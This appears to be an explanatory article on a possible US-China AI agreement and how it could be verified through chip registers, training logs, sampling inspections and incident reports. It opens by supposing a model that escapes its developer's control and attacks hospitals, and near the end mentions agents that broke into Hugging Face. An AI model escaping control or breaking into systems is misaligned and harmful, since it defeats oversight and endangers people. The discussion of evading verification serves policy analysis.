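People who favour an agreement think the competition argument leaves out a danger the two countries share. A model that escapes its developer's control in Shenzhen could attack hospitals in Ohio, and one that escapes in San Francisco could do the same in Shenzhen. Neither government gains from winning the race if its own model then escapes control. Each is in a similar position to a company that would slow down if it could be sure its competitor would too.

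Rivals have reached such agreements before. In 1963, a few months after the Cuban missile crisis, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space. In 1987 the two superpowers agreed to scrap their medium-range missiles, and they destroyed nearly 2,700 while inspectors from the other side watched. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons.

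China has also been more willing than the United States to discuss global rules. It signed the summit declarations at Bletchley and at Paris in 2025. The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026) reports that China does not oppose international oversight within the UN, whereas the United States sees no need for global controls. Chinese developers already work under rules at home. Companies must register public chatbots with a regulator, though the rules are largely about political content.

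Still, China risks little by making these statements. A country that is behind has an obvious interest in slowing the leader, and can praise oversight that it expects the Americans to refuse. China's statements don't show that it would admit foreign inspectors to its data centres. The only way to find out is to offer a deal that would require both sides to give something up, which Trump has declined to do.

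Støre told the Journal that he hears Trump saying "the only thing that matters" is to beat China. His own group is trying to write rules without the United States or China. Carney has proposed a "technology stability" body to set norms. The group could also agree on tests and make them a condition of selling in its markets. It might gain real influence that way, as the EU has, but it could not limit what American and Chinese companies train for their own use.

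The Biological Weapons Convention shows why promises alone would not satisfy sceptics of an AI treaty. It had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union signed it in 1972, then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history. Supporters and opponents of a treaty can both accept that an agreement would have to be verifiable.

### What verification would require

The Paris signatories mentioned verification only briefly. The Élysée's version of their text, *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), lists it among the areas where results are urgently needed, as does the Dutch version. Canada's version, which may be an earlier draft, omits the word. None of the three describes how verification would work.

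Most serious proposals for verifying international AI agreements start with chips. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, only a few factories in the world can make the best ones, and a large data centre uses so much electricity that satellites and power companies can detect it. Inspectors would need a register of the chips in each country, based on factory and sales records, and the right to visit the sites where they are kept. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024), by Akash Wasil and colleagues, describes ten techniques, some of which, such as satellite imagery, don't need the monitored country's permission.

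Inspectors need to know how chips are being used as well as where they are, because the same chips can train a forbidden model or run one that answers customers' questions. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell these uses apart. Each chip would occasionally save a record of the model it was working on. The developer would keep a log of its training, and inspectors would rerun small parts of the training to check that the log was true and matched the records on the chips.

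Inspectors would need to check only a small sample of chips. Suppose a country has two million registered chips like Nvidia's H100 and secretly uses some of them for a training run of 10^26 operations. To finish in six months with the chips running at 40% of top speed, it would need about 16,000 of them, or 0.8%. Inspectors would need to check fewer than 400 chips, chosen at random, to have a 95% chance of finding at least one used in the run.

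Chip inspections work much less well as algorithms improve. If the computation needed for the same ability falls to one-sixth each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after two years the secret run would need only about 440 chips. Inspectors would have to check more than 13,000 chips to have the same chance of catching it. They would also miss any chips the country had kept off the register, and foreigners cannot easily count the output of China's growing chip industry.

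Inspectors who visited once a year would often discover a six-month training run only after it had finished, when somebody could already have copied the model elsewhere. Developers would also worry that inspectors, who might work for a rival government, could steal the model's weights or learn how it was trained. Chips would need trustworthy hardware that confirms what they have done without revealing the details. Researchers have designs for such hardware, but the millions of chips already in data centres were not built with it.

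Limits on computing power would also not address some of the danger. Counting chips would not have shown how OpenAI was supervising the agents that broke into Hugging Face. Checking that requires evaluators inside the company. Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to this, but admitting American evaluators to an American company is much less sensitive than admitting Chinese ones would be.

Governments could start with incident reports and model tests, which are easier to check than a limit on training. When a country reports an incident, others can compare the details with their own records, and two laboratories can run the same test on the same model to see whether their results agree. Neither requires trusting a rival, and both could be ready in the year that Guterres wants. A limit on training would take longer, because governments would first have to pay for the inspection tools and try them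 out, perhaps in friendly countries' data centres before asking to inspect Chinese ones.
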